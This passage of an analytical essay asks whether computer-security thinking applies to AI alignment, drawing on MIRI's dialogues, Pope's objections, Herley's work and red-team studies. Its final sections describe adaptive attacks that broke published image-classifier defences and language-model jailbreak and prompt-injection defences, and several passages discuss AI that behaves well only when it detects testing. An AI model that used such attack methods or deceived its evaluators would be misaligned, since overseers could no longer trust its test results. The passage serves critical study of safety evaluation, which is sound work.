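The problem is worse when the skill is rare. If one candidate in 100 has it, and a founder who interviews them likes 90 per cent of those who have it and 30 per cent of those who don't, only about 3 per cent of the candidates he likes will have the skill. But a founder can also ask candidates to break into something. If half the skilled candidates can do it and only 1 per cent of the others can, about a third of those who succeed will have the skill. These numbers are invented, but they show why a practical test can help someone who is bad at judging candidates by how they talk. Graham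 believed that time was the only external test of good design. Security has a faster one, because even Topaz could see that a candidate had made a drone hand over money.

Several readers of MIRI's dialogue proposed tests like this. One wanted to put a copy of the drone system in an isolated environment and pay anyone who broke it. Another asked why Coral didn't suggest paying $10 million for each demonstrated security hole. Such bug bounties put the system under real optimisation pressure without requiring the founder to imagine any attacks himself.

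Another reader replied that bug bounties often fail because companies refuse to pay for flaws that the person in charge considers unimportant. Topaz would probably do this, since he thinks it is silly to worry about buffer overflows, in which an overlong message overwrites nearby memory and can make the computer run an attacker's instructions. A company could avoid the problem by letting an independent judge decide what to pay. It would still need someone who could redesign the system, because a bounty only reveals flaws.

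The best evidence against Coral's claim is one reader's account of a large medical equipment company that decided to take security more seriously and put a development manager in charge. He hired consultants, took training courses and went to hackers' conferences such as DEF CON. After some years he knew the field well enough to judge the consultants' work and hire real security people. The reader thought the company had become "OK" at security. Nobody has confirmed the story, but if it is accurate, a company whose managers lacked security skill learned to recognise it by spending money and tolerating some failures.

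The same reader warned that this would stop working if every company tried it at once, because the beginners would mostly meet each other. It also took years, which Topaz does not think he has. Coral suggests a quicker way when she imagines a rival company led by someone Bruce Schneier vouches for. Investors who took this approach would only need to know whom to ask for a recommendation.

### Whether an adviser can help without authority

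Amber proposes that the investors get Topaz to appoint a special adviser on robustness. Coral expects this to fail however good the adviser is, because an outsider brought in by the investors would have to win an argument for every inconvenient request and would soon use up the founder's goodwill. For a new kind of secure operating system, she would want three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a co-founder.

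Amber asks Coral to be polite when she talks to Topaz, to play down the seriousness of the problems and not to bring up far-fetched programming errors. Amber wants her to begin with cheap measures, rather than tell him to start again in another programming language or set up a board to review every change. Each request makes sense as a way to keep Topaz listening, but together they rule out much of what might make the drones secure. Coral warns that an adviser who accepts such limits may feel she has succeeded because the founder now agrees with her, even though the drones are no safer.

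Suppose the drones will be secure only if the adviser wins 20 separate arguments. If she has a 90 per cent chance of winning each, she wins them all about 12 per cent of the time. If a co-founder's authority raises each chance to 99 per cent, that rises to about 82 per cent. Authority matters less if two or three measures would prevent most of the harm.

The reader who described the medical equipment company also knew of a large company in another industry that had trained its security staff in the same way. After some years, the staff got fed up with their lack of influence and left for careers in "real" security. This supports Coral, but an adviser can have influence without the founder's respect. Another reader mentioned Schneier's proposal to make software companies legally liable for insecure products. Such a law would give a founder a financial reason to listen to an adviser even if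 he found her tiresome.

### How much longer secure development takes

Coral gives Amber a figure for the delay. A secure version of a new product needs at least two years more than a careless version, or 50 per cent more, whichever is less:

extra time ≥ the smaller of 2 years and 0.5 × careless development time

If a careless team would need one year, a careful team needs at least 18 months. Four years become six, and ten become 12. Coral calls this a very optimistic lower bound, but she does not explain where the numbers come from.

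Coral has a better argument that some delay is unavoidable. Amber hopes that careful teams might work so cleanly that they finish first. Coral answers that if a fast and careful method existed, a competitor with the same tools could leave out the careful parts and finish even faster. This is convincing for steps that a competitor can skip, such as reviewing every line of code. It is less convincing for care that saves time by preventing mistakes, though Coral points out that careless teams fix only the mistakes that ordinary testing reveals and release the product with the rest unfixed.

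Coral also denies that a team can add security at the end. Attackers can affect the parts of a system that face the internet, everything those parts interact with, and everything that interacts with those in turn. She concludes that the company must build all of it robustly and accept a less ambitious product. She says OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu (a popular version of Linux) does, because OpenBSD's developers could not review that much code.

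A reader of MIRI's dialogue offered the operating system Qubes as a counterexample. Qubes runs programs in separate compartments, so an attacker who takes over one can't easily reach the others. Roughly speaking, its developers need a flawless hypervisor, the program that keeps the compartments apart, rather than a flawless operating system. Another reader replied that Qubes does not protect valuable data from a fault in the program that handles it, and added that Qubes could work only because brilliant security people led the project with as much authority as they wanted, and accepted worse graphics and a less convenient display. The first reader agreed. Qubes therefore counts against Coral's claim that a team must build everything robustly, but it supports her view of who should be in charge. The second reader thought that Apple's iPhone software counted against that view, because it had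 become surprisingly secure even though, in the reader's opinion, Apple usually put the user's convenience first.

Founders have commercial reasons not to wait. Graham estimated that launching too slowly had probably killed a hundred times more start-ups than launching too fast, and in 2005 he had advised founders to ignore heavy-duty security at first. He had ordinary start-ups in mind, whose first users tolerate a lot of problems. Coral agrees that a company can sensibly fix faults as they appear if its product handles no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone. Topaz is applying advice that works well for most founders to a case it doesn't fit.

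The delay also makes it hard to replace him. If Topaz would need four years, a careful rival who starts on the same day needs at least six, unless it has far more resources or some other major advantage. Funding that rival could make things worse if its leader turned out to be another Topaz, because both companies would then hurry.

### What visible concern tells investors

Coral thinks Amber's fellow investors would choose another Topaz, or someone more plausible. She imagines a founder who looks sober, often says he is terribly concerned about cybersecurity, and promises that his system will reject over 9,000 common passwords. He shows 36 of them on a slide, and the investors are especially impressed when one investor sees his own password there.

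Founders can easily talk like this, and may mean every word, whether they will build secure systems or insecure ones. An investor therefore learns about as little from such talk as from a developer's confidence. Even delaying a launch would show only that the founder cared about security.

As evidence that real investors are fooled, Coral points to the many websites with the password rule she criticised in the first dialogue. She says the rule reassures customers and investors, and evidently nobody with enough knowledge and status told the sites' chief executives that it was embarrassing.

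A reader gave two reasons to doubt this. First, a password alone isn't enough to measure how hard it is to guess, because that depends on how the user chose it. A program that picks at random from the roughly 7 × 10^35 strings of 6 to 20 letters and digits could produce "aaaaaaaaaa", and the website receives only the result. Second, most companies have little to gain from better passwords, so it is often rational not to invest much in security. Topaz's company could lose its own money, so it has a much stronger reason to consult experts. The password rule may therefore be better evidence of what companies stand to lose than of what their investors can recognise.

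### The logistic curve and the starting odds

Amber asks Coral to try anyway, since raising the chance of secure drones from 0 to 10 per cent would be very valuable. Coral replies that effort usually multiplies the odds of success and does not add a fixed number of percentage points:

new odds of success = old odds × improvement

chance of success = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1, a chance of about 0.0001 per cent. If he listened to a few tips, his odds might improve fivefold, to 200,000 to 1 against, or about 0.0005 per cent. The same improvement would take a project with a 15 per cent chance from odds of 15:85 to 75:85, or about 47 per cent. That gain of 32 percentage points is some 80,000 times as large as the gain for Topaz.

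The dialogue's title refers to the S-shaped logistic curve produced by plotting the chance of success against the logarithm of the odds. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The odds would have to be more than 100,000 times better to reach the 10 per cent chance Amber hopes for, so Coral recommends putting the effort elsewhere.

Coral gives up because she judges that Topaz would accept one or two easy suggestions and reject the rest. The curve alone would not justify giving up, since nine fivefold improvements in a row would raise his chance of success to 66 per cent. The first would contribute as much to that result as the ninth, although it would seem to achieve nothing at the time.

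Coral has no data for the starting odds. She infers them from how rare the mindset is, how novel the project is, and what Amber has told her about Topaz, whom she has never met. She admits that Amber may have misrepresented him. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that she has misjudged him, and his project would then have a 15 per cent chance of success, his overall chance is at least 0.15 per cent, or 1,500 times her figure. One reader asked whether Coral could make a million predictions like this and be wrong only once, and said that doubting one's own model is a large part of the security mindset. Company records couldn't confirm her figure. If 3,000 companies like his had all failed, a statistician could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 succeed.

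The same reader named PayPal as a company that had not expected fraud but succeeded largely because it became good at fighting it. The counterexample is imperfect because PayPal's founders had started out writing security software for handheld devices. But it suggests that a company can begin without a plan for its main security problem and survive long enough to make one.

The odds also depend on what counts as success. A reader who had worked for a fraud prevention consultancy said that banks know they lose money to fraud every year and accept it as a small part of their costs. They take some precautions, but not the much more elaborate ones security experts would like. Losses 100 times as large would ruin them, but they think that unlikely. Another reader was less comfortable, because small holes may grow unexpectedly. Such a company is insecure by Coral's standard but may stay in business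 for decades.

Coral accepts this reasoning when something limits the losses. She asks whether the drones carry only part of the company's cash, whether the company could reimburse every customer for a day's losses, and whether someone checks printed receipts against the accounts each day. Amber says no. If the company had 1,000 drones and each could spend at most $500 a day, thieves who fooled every drone on the same day would get $500,000, which a company with $100 million could survive. Its survival would no longer depend on the assumption that nobody can fool the drones, and a founder could adopt the limit on an accountant's advice. Yudkowsky doubts that AGI developers will have any such limit, because he thinks their first serious failure could kill everyone.

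### Six requirements for an AGI project

In the same month, Yudkowsky applied these ideas to real AI developers. He had complained that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no AGI project worth joining, and an AI researcher asked him what a good project would need. MIRI's staff wanted to publish his answer for years but never managed a revision they were happy with, and in May 2022 they released the draft almost unchanged as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). It describes several levels of performance on each dimension, from "token" upwards.

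| Dimension | Token level | Adequate level |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | People who oppose the very idea of aligning AGI do not hold power | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Staff may keep some discoveries secret, at a moderate cost to themselves | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
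| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Common good commitment | Leaders don't openly favour a dictatorship under themselves | Leaders commit explicitly to humanity's long-term good and put avoiding harm first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what they want | A technical lead with the full security mindset has effectively unlimited authority |
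| Resources | The project can attract more money and good researchers | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

The demands for secrecy follow from Yudkowsky's prediction that, for at least a year, a project would have an AGI that it could not yet use safely to prevent others from building dangerous ones. During that time, anyone who obtained the code could remove its safeguards and destroy the world. A lead over competitors gives the project time for safety work, and Coral's lower bound requires at most two years of it.

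A good project needs all six. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being adequate, all six would be adequate about 1.6 per cent of the time. If the commitment to the common good were certain, the chance would rise only to about 3.1 per cent. A weak project also cannot fix itself by joining a strong one. Yudkowsky argued that if a project with thorough staff screening merges with one that only has confidentiality agreements, the merged project will have some unscreened staff.

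### Why goodwill and skill are separate requirements

Yudkowsky listed common good commitment separately from alignment mindset, which allowed for a project whose leaders sincerely want the best for everyone and still can't build a safe AI. He gave Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, as a partial example. In his account, Page rightly believed that it would be wrong to mistreat a conscious being because it was made of silicon, but also expected AGI to be friendly automatically, and so was liable to see trying to align it as keeping it "chained up". If Yudkowsky described him fairly, Page's concern for AI systems made him less willing to accept precautions.

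Common good commitment covers one part of good intentions, concern, which is the wish to do no harm. The other part, confidence, counts against a project, because an adequate alignment mindset requires everyone to expect alignment to be extremely hard and dangerous. A developer who sincerely believes its precautions will work may therefore have common good commitment but lack an adequate alignment mindset.

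Yudkowsky thought good intentions mattered. He expected the first usable AGI to give its operators a veto over what anyone else could do with such systems. If they misused that veto, for instance by denying rights to nearly all conscious beings because those beings were digital, the result could be worse than human extinction. A skilled project with bad aims would also be a disaster, so he required both skill and good aims. He thought a project's commitment to good aims was relatively easy to improve, though its leaders would have to do more than nod along or publish a mission statement. He called the difficulty of alignment mindset "the real killer", because he knew of no clear instructions that would help a project without that mindset improve.

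He judged that two leading developers, OpenAI (which later released ChatGPT) and Google's DeepMind, were both still on the flat bottom of the logistic curve for alignment mindset and had a long way to go on common good commitment. He thought OpenAI was doing significantly better safety research but was further behind overall. MIRI said in the same year that it knew of no project that met all its conditions.

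The document gives outsiders no way to check these ratings. Yudkowsky wrote that a new project could probably get an adequate alignment mindset only by trusting him or Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, although he did not rule out a project under Paul Christiano. He may be an excellent judge, but by Graham's paradox most readers couldn't tell, and his confidence is weak evidence for the same reason that a developer's is. Secrecy makes checking harder still, because a project with adequate closure and operational security would hide much of what an outside expert would need to judge its technical lead.

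When the document came out in 2022, a reader asked whether it was encouraging that Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer concentrating on alignment research. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that it was discouraging, because both men felt their past efforts had failed and neither knew of a new direction promising enough to work on.

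## 2018 to 2026: the dispute over whether security reasoning applies to trained models

Yudkowsky's dialogues are mostly about passwords, operating systems and drones. Programmers write the instructions for such systems, whereas AI developers train their models. After 2017, people who knew computer security or machine learning argued about how far the lessons of security applied to machine learning. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI where Yudkowsky also published.

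### Lessons from twenty years of software security

In *Security Mindset* (2022), the pseudonymous writer elspood, who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since September 2000, made one detailed case for applying the lessons of computer security to AI. The writer used to tell programmers that "security doesn't happen by accident", and argued that alignment won't either. A system that nobody designed to withstand a particular kind of failure will be vulnerable to it, although with luck nothing will trigger it.

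To make programmers think about failure, elspood asked them to write at least three "abuser stories" for every new feature. For an online shop, they might ask what happens if a customer orders 2^64 + 1 items, which a computer with 64-bit numbers may record as one item. They might also ask what happens if a customer pays minus $100 or types a small program into the order details box. Most software engineers found this way of thinking hard to learn, but a team's chances improved greatly if one or two members became security "champions". This is weak evidence against Coral's view that such people achieve nothing without high authority.

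One of elspood's clients failed a test every year for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker submits text that other visitors' browsers run as a program. Each year the client wrote a more complicated filter to block the text elspood had used the year before, and elspood got past it with different text. The proper fix is for the website to convert everything users submit into a form that browsers display but never run. The case illustrates Coral's distinction between blocking attacks and removing an assumption, but it comes from elspood's work experience rather than a fictional dialogue.

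The software industry had to see many such attacks before most programmers understood how to prevent them. AI researchers may not get many real examples of a serious failure, elspood thought, because the first would have a high chance of killing everyone. A reader objected that a few people had known from the start the right way to stop cross-site scripting. The reply was that this knowledge had spread slowly even among security people, so the average machine learning engineer would probably go on doing unsafe things for a long time.

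According to elspood, how strongly an organisation's leaders supported security best predicted how many security faults it had. In practice, that support meant the incentives they set. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a security fault as closed without fixing it. A chief executive who only praised safety at monthly meetings would achieve much less. This is good evidence for the weak reading, because it implies that leaders' concern helps mainly when it changes what their staff gain or lose.

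At the end of the post, elspood estimated that only a few substantial programs could go a year under million-dollar bug bounties without a payout, and concluded that people should expect nothing less than "total annihilation" from an unaligned superintelligence. The estimate is about software under attack, but the conclusion also requires claims about what a superintelligence would want and could do, which experience with web applications can't provide. In the discussion below the post, elspood was more cautious, calling alignment a separate problem from software security in many ways and saying that people might even solve alignment first.

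### Whether a training process thinks back

The most direct challenge came from the machine learning researcher Quintin Pope, who argued in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that the part of alignment concerned with giving AI good values is unlike security because there is usually no intelligent opponent looking for flaws in the method.

A filter that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will find the ones that get through and use only those. By contrast, Pope considered a training method that gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time to be very close to a full solution, because the training process will not detect the failures and start producing more of them.

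He also thought machine learning was too strange for intuitions from any other field to apply. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, or double its size without changing anything else, and it will often work well. Rearranging the steps of a cryptographic procedure would usually produce nonsense or a serious security hole. These differences mostly show that models tolerate changes that weren't chosen to cause harm. Coral's one-kilobyte program would also pass a billion random tests. She feared that someone would search for rare failures, and Pope agreed that ChatGPT, which behaved well in the vast majority of ordinary conversations, failed quickly against a clever user.

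Pope replied that the user is the attacker in such cases, since ChatGPT did not steer normal conversations towards messages that would make it break its rules. He added that people aren't perfectly robust either, since extreme pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone act badly. For Pope, what mattered was whether a person or an AI tries to avoid such situations, and he thought it far easier to build an AI that does than one that no input can corrupt. He was describing the chatbots of early 2023, so this part of his argument depends on later models also trying to avoid such situations.

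Pope accepted that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. He denied that the possibility of such an AI makes today's training adversarial. He argued that developers should aim not to create a hostile intelligence, and noted that Yudkowsky shared this aim but thought it much harder to achieve than Pope did. Pope also pointed out that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children, the only powerful general intelligences anyone has experience raising.

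A reader answered that developers need the security mindset before they train anything, because their choice of training data and measure of success largely determines whether the finished AI will work against them. The reader thought most choices would produce a misaligned AI. Pope thought researchers had made enormous progress, mainly because large models already have a good sense of what people mean by the time their final training begins. Both agreed that the training process itself isn't trying to trick anyone, but they disagreed about how few choices would produce an aligned AI.

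If Pope is right, the strong reading fails, because a well-meaning team could hit a large target without unusual skill. The middle reading would also weaken, because developers would have reason to doubt models whose faults showed up in ordinary testing. Outsiders could then give more weight to the developers' confidence in their other models. The weak reading would survive, since even Pope's imagined method fails one time in 100. If developers used it to train 100 systems separately, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one had bad values.

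### Search without an enemy

Developers can apply optimisation pressure themselves by repeatedly changing a model until it passes a test. Suppose every version of a model has the same hidden fault, and a safety test misses it one time in 100. A developer who tests one version has a 99 per cent chance of finding the fault. But a developer who makes an irrelevant change after each failure and tests again has about a 63 per cent chance of getting a pass within 100 attempts.

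Nobody in this example wants to deceive the test. The developer may sincerely believe the last change fixed the problem, and will feel as confident as a developer whose change did fix it. So the example supports the middle reading without assuming that a model or a training process "thinks back".

The comparison with attackers has limits. Real changes often do remove faults, and a developer can restore most of the protection by setting aside a second test and using it only once, at the end. Developers partly control the pressure in training, so those who know about it can reduce it, whereas a company that puts its software on the internet can't stop attackers from searching for flaws.

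### Remembered failures and forgotten successes

Another objection is that listing every possible danger is a good way to gain a reputation for foresight in the security profession. lc (2023) observed in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* that nobody notices when a large company doesn't suffer a ransomware attack, and that people routinely call security standards "horrific" even though online banking works well nearly all the time. A person who predicts that a new product will have a security hole gets credit if it does, and if it doesn't, everyone has forgotten the prediction within three years.

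lc lists several other factors with the same effect. Predictions of disaster raise the importance and pay of security researchers. People who think computer security is a serious social problem are more likely to enter the profession. Beginners also underestimate defenders, and are often shocked at how many of their attacks "almost" work. One example is Rowhammer, which corrupts computer memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. lc thinks such attacks usually fail in practice because engineers at cloud companies have anticipated them, in small details that most security people know nothing about.

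Security professionals partly remedy this by telling critics, in a rude slogan, to show a proof of concept or leave. A proof of concept is a working demonstration of an attack. lc illustrated its value with an imaginary conversation about fingerd, a real program that showed people on a network who was logged in. In 1988 a program by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread across the early internet partly by exploiting a fault in fingerd.

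In the first version of the conversation, a guest at a party warns fingerd's programmer that an overlong message might overwrite part of the computer's memory. They discuss this in general terms and agree to protect the memory that holds the program's code. The real attack still works, because their defence only stops one that normally can't happen.

In the second version, the programmer demands a demonstration, and the guest spends eight weeks building one. The sample program sets aside 64 bytes for a password without checking its length. A long enough password overwrites a stored address that determines where the program goes next, so an attacker can make the program run instructions hidden in the password itself. The programmer now understands the problem and blocks the computer from running instructions in that part of memory. lc admits that a skilled attacker would get around this too.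 The real fix would be to change the programming language or the compiler so that such overwriting is impossible, which is what Coral would recommend. lc complains that people who reason without examples often don't know which assumption to remove.

Readers of lc's post replied that a working attack proves a system has a vulnerability, but no similar demonstration can prove that it has none. Requiring a demonstration of every threat would leave out some real ones, though it would also exclude imagined threats that are not real. In 2023 few people outside AI companies could study the most capable models closely enough to demonstrate anything about them, and no one should want a working demonstration of a misaligned superintelligence.

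The dispute also concerns what counts as a demonstration. One researcher called the existing examples of goal misgeneralisation, including their own team's, "pretty weak" as proofs of concept. More varied training data would have fixed those models, whereas a deceptive AI would try to behave well in any test its developers devised. A later reviewer suggested a gentler rule that people who have an argument but no demonstration should admit they are unsure.

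lc did not accuse alignment researchers of exaggerating for money, and described those they had met as "extraordinarily sincere". The middle reading applies to them as well. If pessimists would predict disaster for nearly every new technology, whether or not it was dangerous, their sincere alarm is as weak a piece of evidence as a developer's sincere confidence. Another reader recalled the motto that the Royal Society chose in the 1660s, which means roughly "take nobody's word for it".

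In 2026 the security blog flyingpenguin made a similar complaint about a developer's own warnings. It criticised Anthropic's roughly 250-page document on Claude Mythos for using words such as "sophisticated" and "concerning" where the security industry would expect a confusion matrix, a table that counts the real faults a tool found, the ones it missed and its false alarms. Anthropic had published working demonstrations, including of the faults in FFmpeg and OpenBSD, and these meet lc's standard for showing that the model could find such faults. They don't show how often the model was wrong, which a buyer or regulator would need to know to compare it with other tools.

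### Claims that experience cannot refute

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research had already given a more general reason why security warnings accumulate. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 point that people can observe that something is insecure, but never that it is secure. Schneier (2016) recommended the paper to his readers as interesting in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*.

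Only a shorter password that nobody will ever guess could refute the claim that a password must have at least 12 characters to be secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the claim, because somebody might still guess it. By contrast, a single successful guess would refute the claim that 12 characters are enough. Experience can therefore show that a security measure is insufficient, but not that it is unnecessary.

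As a result, each newly discovered attack can add a rule, but no observation can remove one. For example, users are told to choose a different password for every account. With 100 accounts and 40-bit passwords, a user would have to remember 4,000 random bits, plus about 525 more to know which password goes with which account. Herley compares this to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

Even the modest claim that a measure improves security is hard to test. If people who follow a rule fare no better than people who ignore it, a defender of the rule can answer that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats also fare equally well until a ship sinks. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of people for several years to see any difference. Without concluding that such rules are useless, Herley asked their supporters to state under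 what conditions a rule should make a visible difference, so that others could check.

The strong reading holds that the security mindset is necessary for success, and this claim cannot be tested as stated. If a well-meaning team without that mindset has run a complex system safely for ten years, a defender can say that the disaster has not happened yet. To make the claim testable, the defender would have to name a period and a kind of attack. Yudkowsky's claim about superintelligence is closer to being testable because he expects failure to be quick and unmistakable, but nobody could safely run the test.

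The middle reading is easier to test, because researchers could compare trusted safeguards with doubted ones over a fixed period. Others can also refute a developer's claim that its safeguards are sufficient, provided the developer says what they are sufficient for.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) treats such refutations as the normal way to make progress. It draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, who held that scientific theories and even mathematical theorems improve when people find counterexamples to them. The paper proposes the same process for security. Someone states exactly what a system guarantees, others look for a case that breaks the guarantee, and whoever stated it then has to revise it.

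LessWrong's topic page on the *Security Mindset* adds to Coral's advice about assumptions by saying that a guarantee should mean something in practice. It also says that building the argument for a guarantee takes a different mindset from finding holes. A company therefore needs to hire more than just people who are good at breaking things.

### The premises that the mindset does not supply

The security mindset leads people to ask how a system could fail, but it doesn't tell them how likely the failure is or how much harm it would do. Someone with Coral's skill could study a chess program and decide that the worst it can do is lose. Christiano's 2016 objection about the drawbacks of looking for hidden flaws first depended on the same limitation.

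Expecting catastrophe requires at least three claims about AI beyond the security mindset itself: that training will often give powerful systems goals their developers did not intend, that such systems could defeat any attempt to stop them, and that developers would not discover and correct the problem in time. Two people with the security mindset can therefore reach very different estimates. If one gives each claim a 90 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones are true, and the other gives each 50 per cent, they will put the chance of catastrophe at about 73 per cent and 13 per cent respectively.

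Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend claims like these in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its tenth chapter compares the alignment of superintelligence with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. The security comparison is about cases that ordinary use never reaches but an intelligent opponent can seek out. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 10*, describes the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe", and calls it a cursed problem. The comparison explains why a rare flaw would matter if a superintelligence were looking for one. Whether it would look depends on the first of the three claims, which security experience can't settle.

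Critics of the book focused on its evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that a book with such a title should be full of evidence, but that this one relied on theory, parables and analogies. The three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say it will help to destroy the world, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Their complaint should still be judged on its merits, as a developer's test results should be. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likewise treated the book's conclusion as dependent on open questions.

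One dispute over these premises concerns evolution. People who expect trained models to behave unpredictably often point out that evolution "trained" humans to seek foods such as gazelle meat, but modern humans seek ice cream instead. They infer that an AI trained to behave well might also pursue something else once its surroundings change.

Pope answered that evolution shapes the genome, which sets up a person's ability to learn, but each person learns most of their habits and values during their own life. The ancient hunter and the modern lover of ice cream are therefore two learners with different experiences. A deployed model is the same learner it was in training, in new surroundings, and Pope argued that it will usually change less than two separately trained learners differ from each other. If he is right, the example gives less reason to expect bad surprises from AI. His argument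 doesn't show that a model trained to behave well will continue to do so. Researchers have to find that out by studying models.

Pope also questioned Yudkowsky's suggestion that optimists are people who have not yet met the hard problems. He argued that long experience of a subject can also make people too pessimistic. Learning theorists once had sound theoretical reasons to expect that very large neural networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new, but the networks worked and the theorists had to revise their assumptions.

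### Whether developers get a second chance

Most engineers, including security engineers, learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers won't be able to learn this way from the first system strong enough to overpower people. In their view, developers can survive mistakes with weaker systems but would not survive a serious mistake with this one. It will also be operating outside the conditions of every earlier test, as Yudkowsky had warned in 2013.

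Yudkowsky and Soares compare superhuman AI to space probes. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler explains that engineers can only approximate the conditions in Mars's atmosphere until a craft enters it. NASA's engineers wanted the Mars Polar Lander to land safely, but it was lost in 1999, probably because its software mistook the jolt of the unfolding legs for contact with the ground and shut off the engines too early. NASA landed Phoenix, a craft of related design, in 2008 after its team had studied what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think a comparable failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it and try again.

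A commenter in the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepted that conditions where mistakes kill everyone differ from conditions where they don't, but said the two might still be alike in the ways that matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though nobody tested it there. The commenter thought an argument this abstract could not show whether AI was more like the machine or the lander.

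How far a method's good record on weaker models applies to the next model is therefore a question of probability. Suppose a safety method has worked on 100 weaker models without a failure. If the next model is similar, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that the method's failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the next model differs in a way that would make the method fail half the time. The total risk of failure is then up to about 7.7 per cent. After 1,000 successes, it would still be up to about 5.3 per cent, because further tests on weaker models do not reduce the risk that the next one is different.

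These figures are invented, but they help show where the disagreement lies. If AI systems become more powerful in small steps, each model will closely resemble one that developers have already tested, and the chance of an important difference at any step may be low. That chance will be higher if ability increases suddenly, or if a model behaves well in tests because it can tell it is being tested.

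The answer matters a great deal for the strong reading. A well-meaning project may learn the security mindset from its failures if it can survive them, as the medical equipment company apparently did over several years, but otherwise it will need people who have that mindset from the beginning. For the middle reading, a developer's record with weaker models supports its confidence about a stronger one only as far as the two are alike, and outsiders should ask what the developer has done to find out how alike they are.

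## 2018 to 2026: defences for AI models, tested by people who did not build them

Since 2018, researchers have come close to testing the middle reading directly. They have attacked published defences for AI models that other people had designed and tested, and compared the results with the designers' own.

### Image classifiers, 2018 and 2020

The first of these studies were about image classifiers, models that label pictures. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Designers of defences usually report the share of altered pictures that a defended classifier still labels correctly.

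Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. They included every defence whose designers claimed protection against an attacker with full access to the model, except two that came with mathematical proofs. That left nine, so they could not have got their result by picking weak ones. Six failed completely, one failed partly and two performed as claimed. Five of the nine had these results:

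| How the defence works | Designers' figure | Figure on re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Records colours in coarse steps and trains on altered pictures | 80% | 30% |
| Compresses the picture or rebuilds it from fragments | Over 60% | 0% |
| Cleans up the picture with a second model | 46% | 9% |
| Resizes and pads the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Trains on altered pictures, some made using an earlier model | 16% | 15% |

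The rows cannot be compared with each other, because the designers used different pictures and let attackers alter them by different amounts. The defence in the last row held. Its designers had claimed less than most because, according to Athalye and colleagues, they had attacked it properly themselves. The other defence that held trained the classifier on altered pictures and kept 47 per cent accuracy. Its designers had also tested it unusually thoroughly. The first defence in the table added coarse colours to the same kind of training and did worse than the training alone, much as the extra reflector weakened Enigma.

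The designers of the random resizing defence had thought of a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out. The designers' confidence had depended on a false assumption about what attackers could do.

Athalye and colleagues advised designers to make specific claims and to test them with adaptive attacks, which are made for the particular defence. Designers largely took the second piece of advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

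Tramèr and colleagues then chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences, aiming for a variety of methods, and substantially weakened all 13. One classifier's designers had reported 50.0 per cent accuracy under attack, but its accuracy in the re-test was 0.16 per cent. Another team had reported that their method detected 71.4 per cent of altered pictures, but it detected none in the re-test.

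There is good evidence that these designers were honest. All of them had published their code or supplied it on request. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted them before publication, all but one team accepted that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. The designers had tried to break their own defences and sincerely believed that they could not, which fits Schneier's observation about ciphers.

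The attackers needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues blamed designers' testing methods, such as reusing an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it. They wrote their paper partly as a tutorial, with exercises for the reader, so they evidently thought designers could learn to do better. That counts a little against the idea that the skill is inborn.

### Language models in 2025

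Researchers later turned to defences for language models, which face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The designers of most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the team succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The designers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, had reported a 2 per cent success rate for attackers, but the team succeeded 96 per cent of the time. PIGuard, a filter, did better than most, but attacks on it still succeeded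 71 per cent of the time.

Most designers had tested their defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that they had not adapted to the defence. Designers who use a fixed list do not search for new weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues concluded that defences with nearly perfect scores on public lists were often among the easiest to break.

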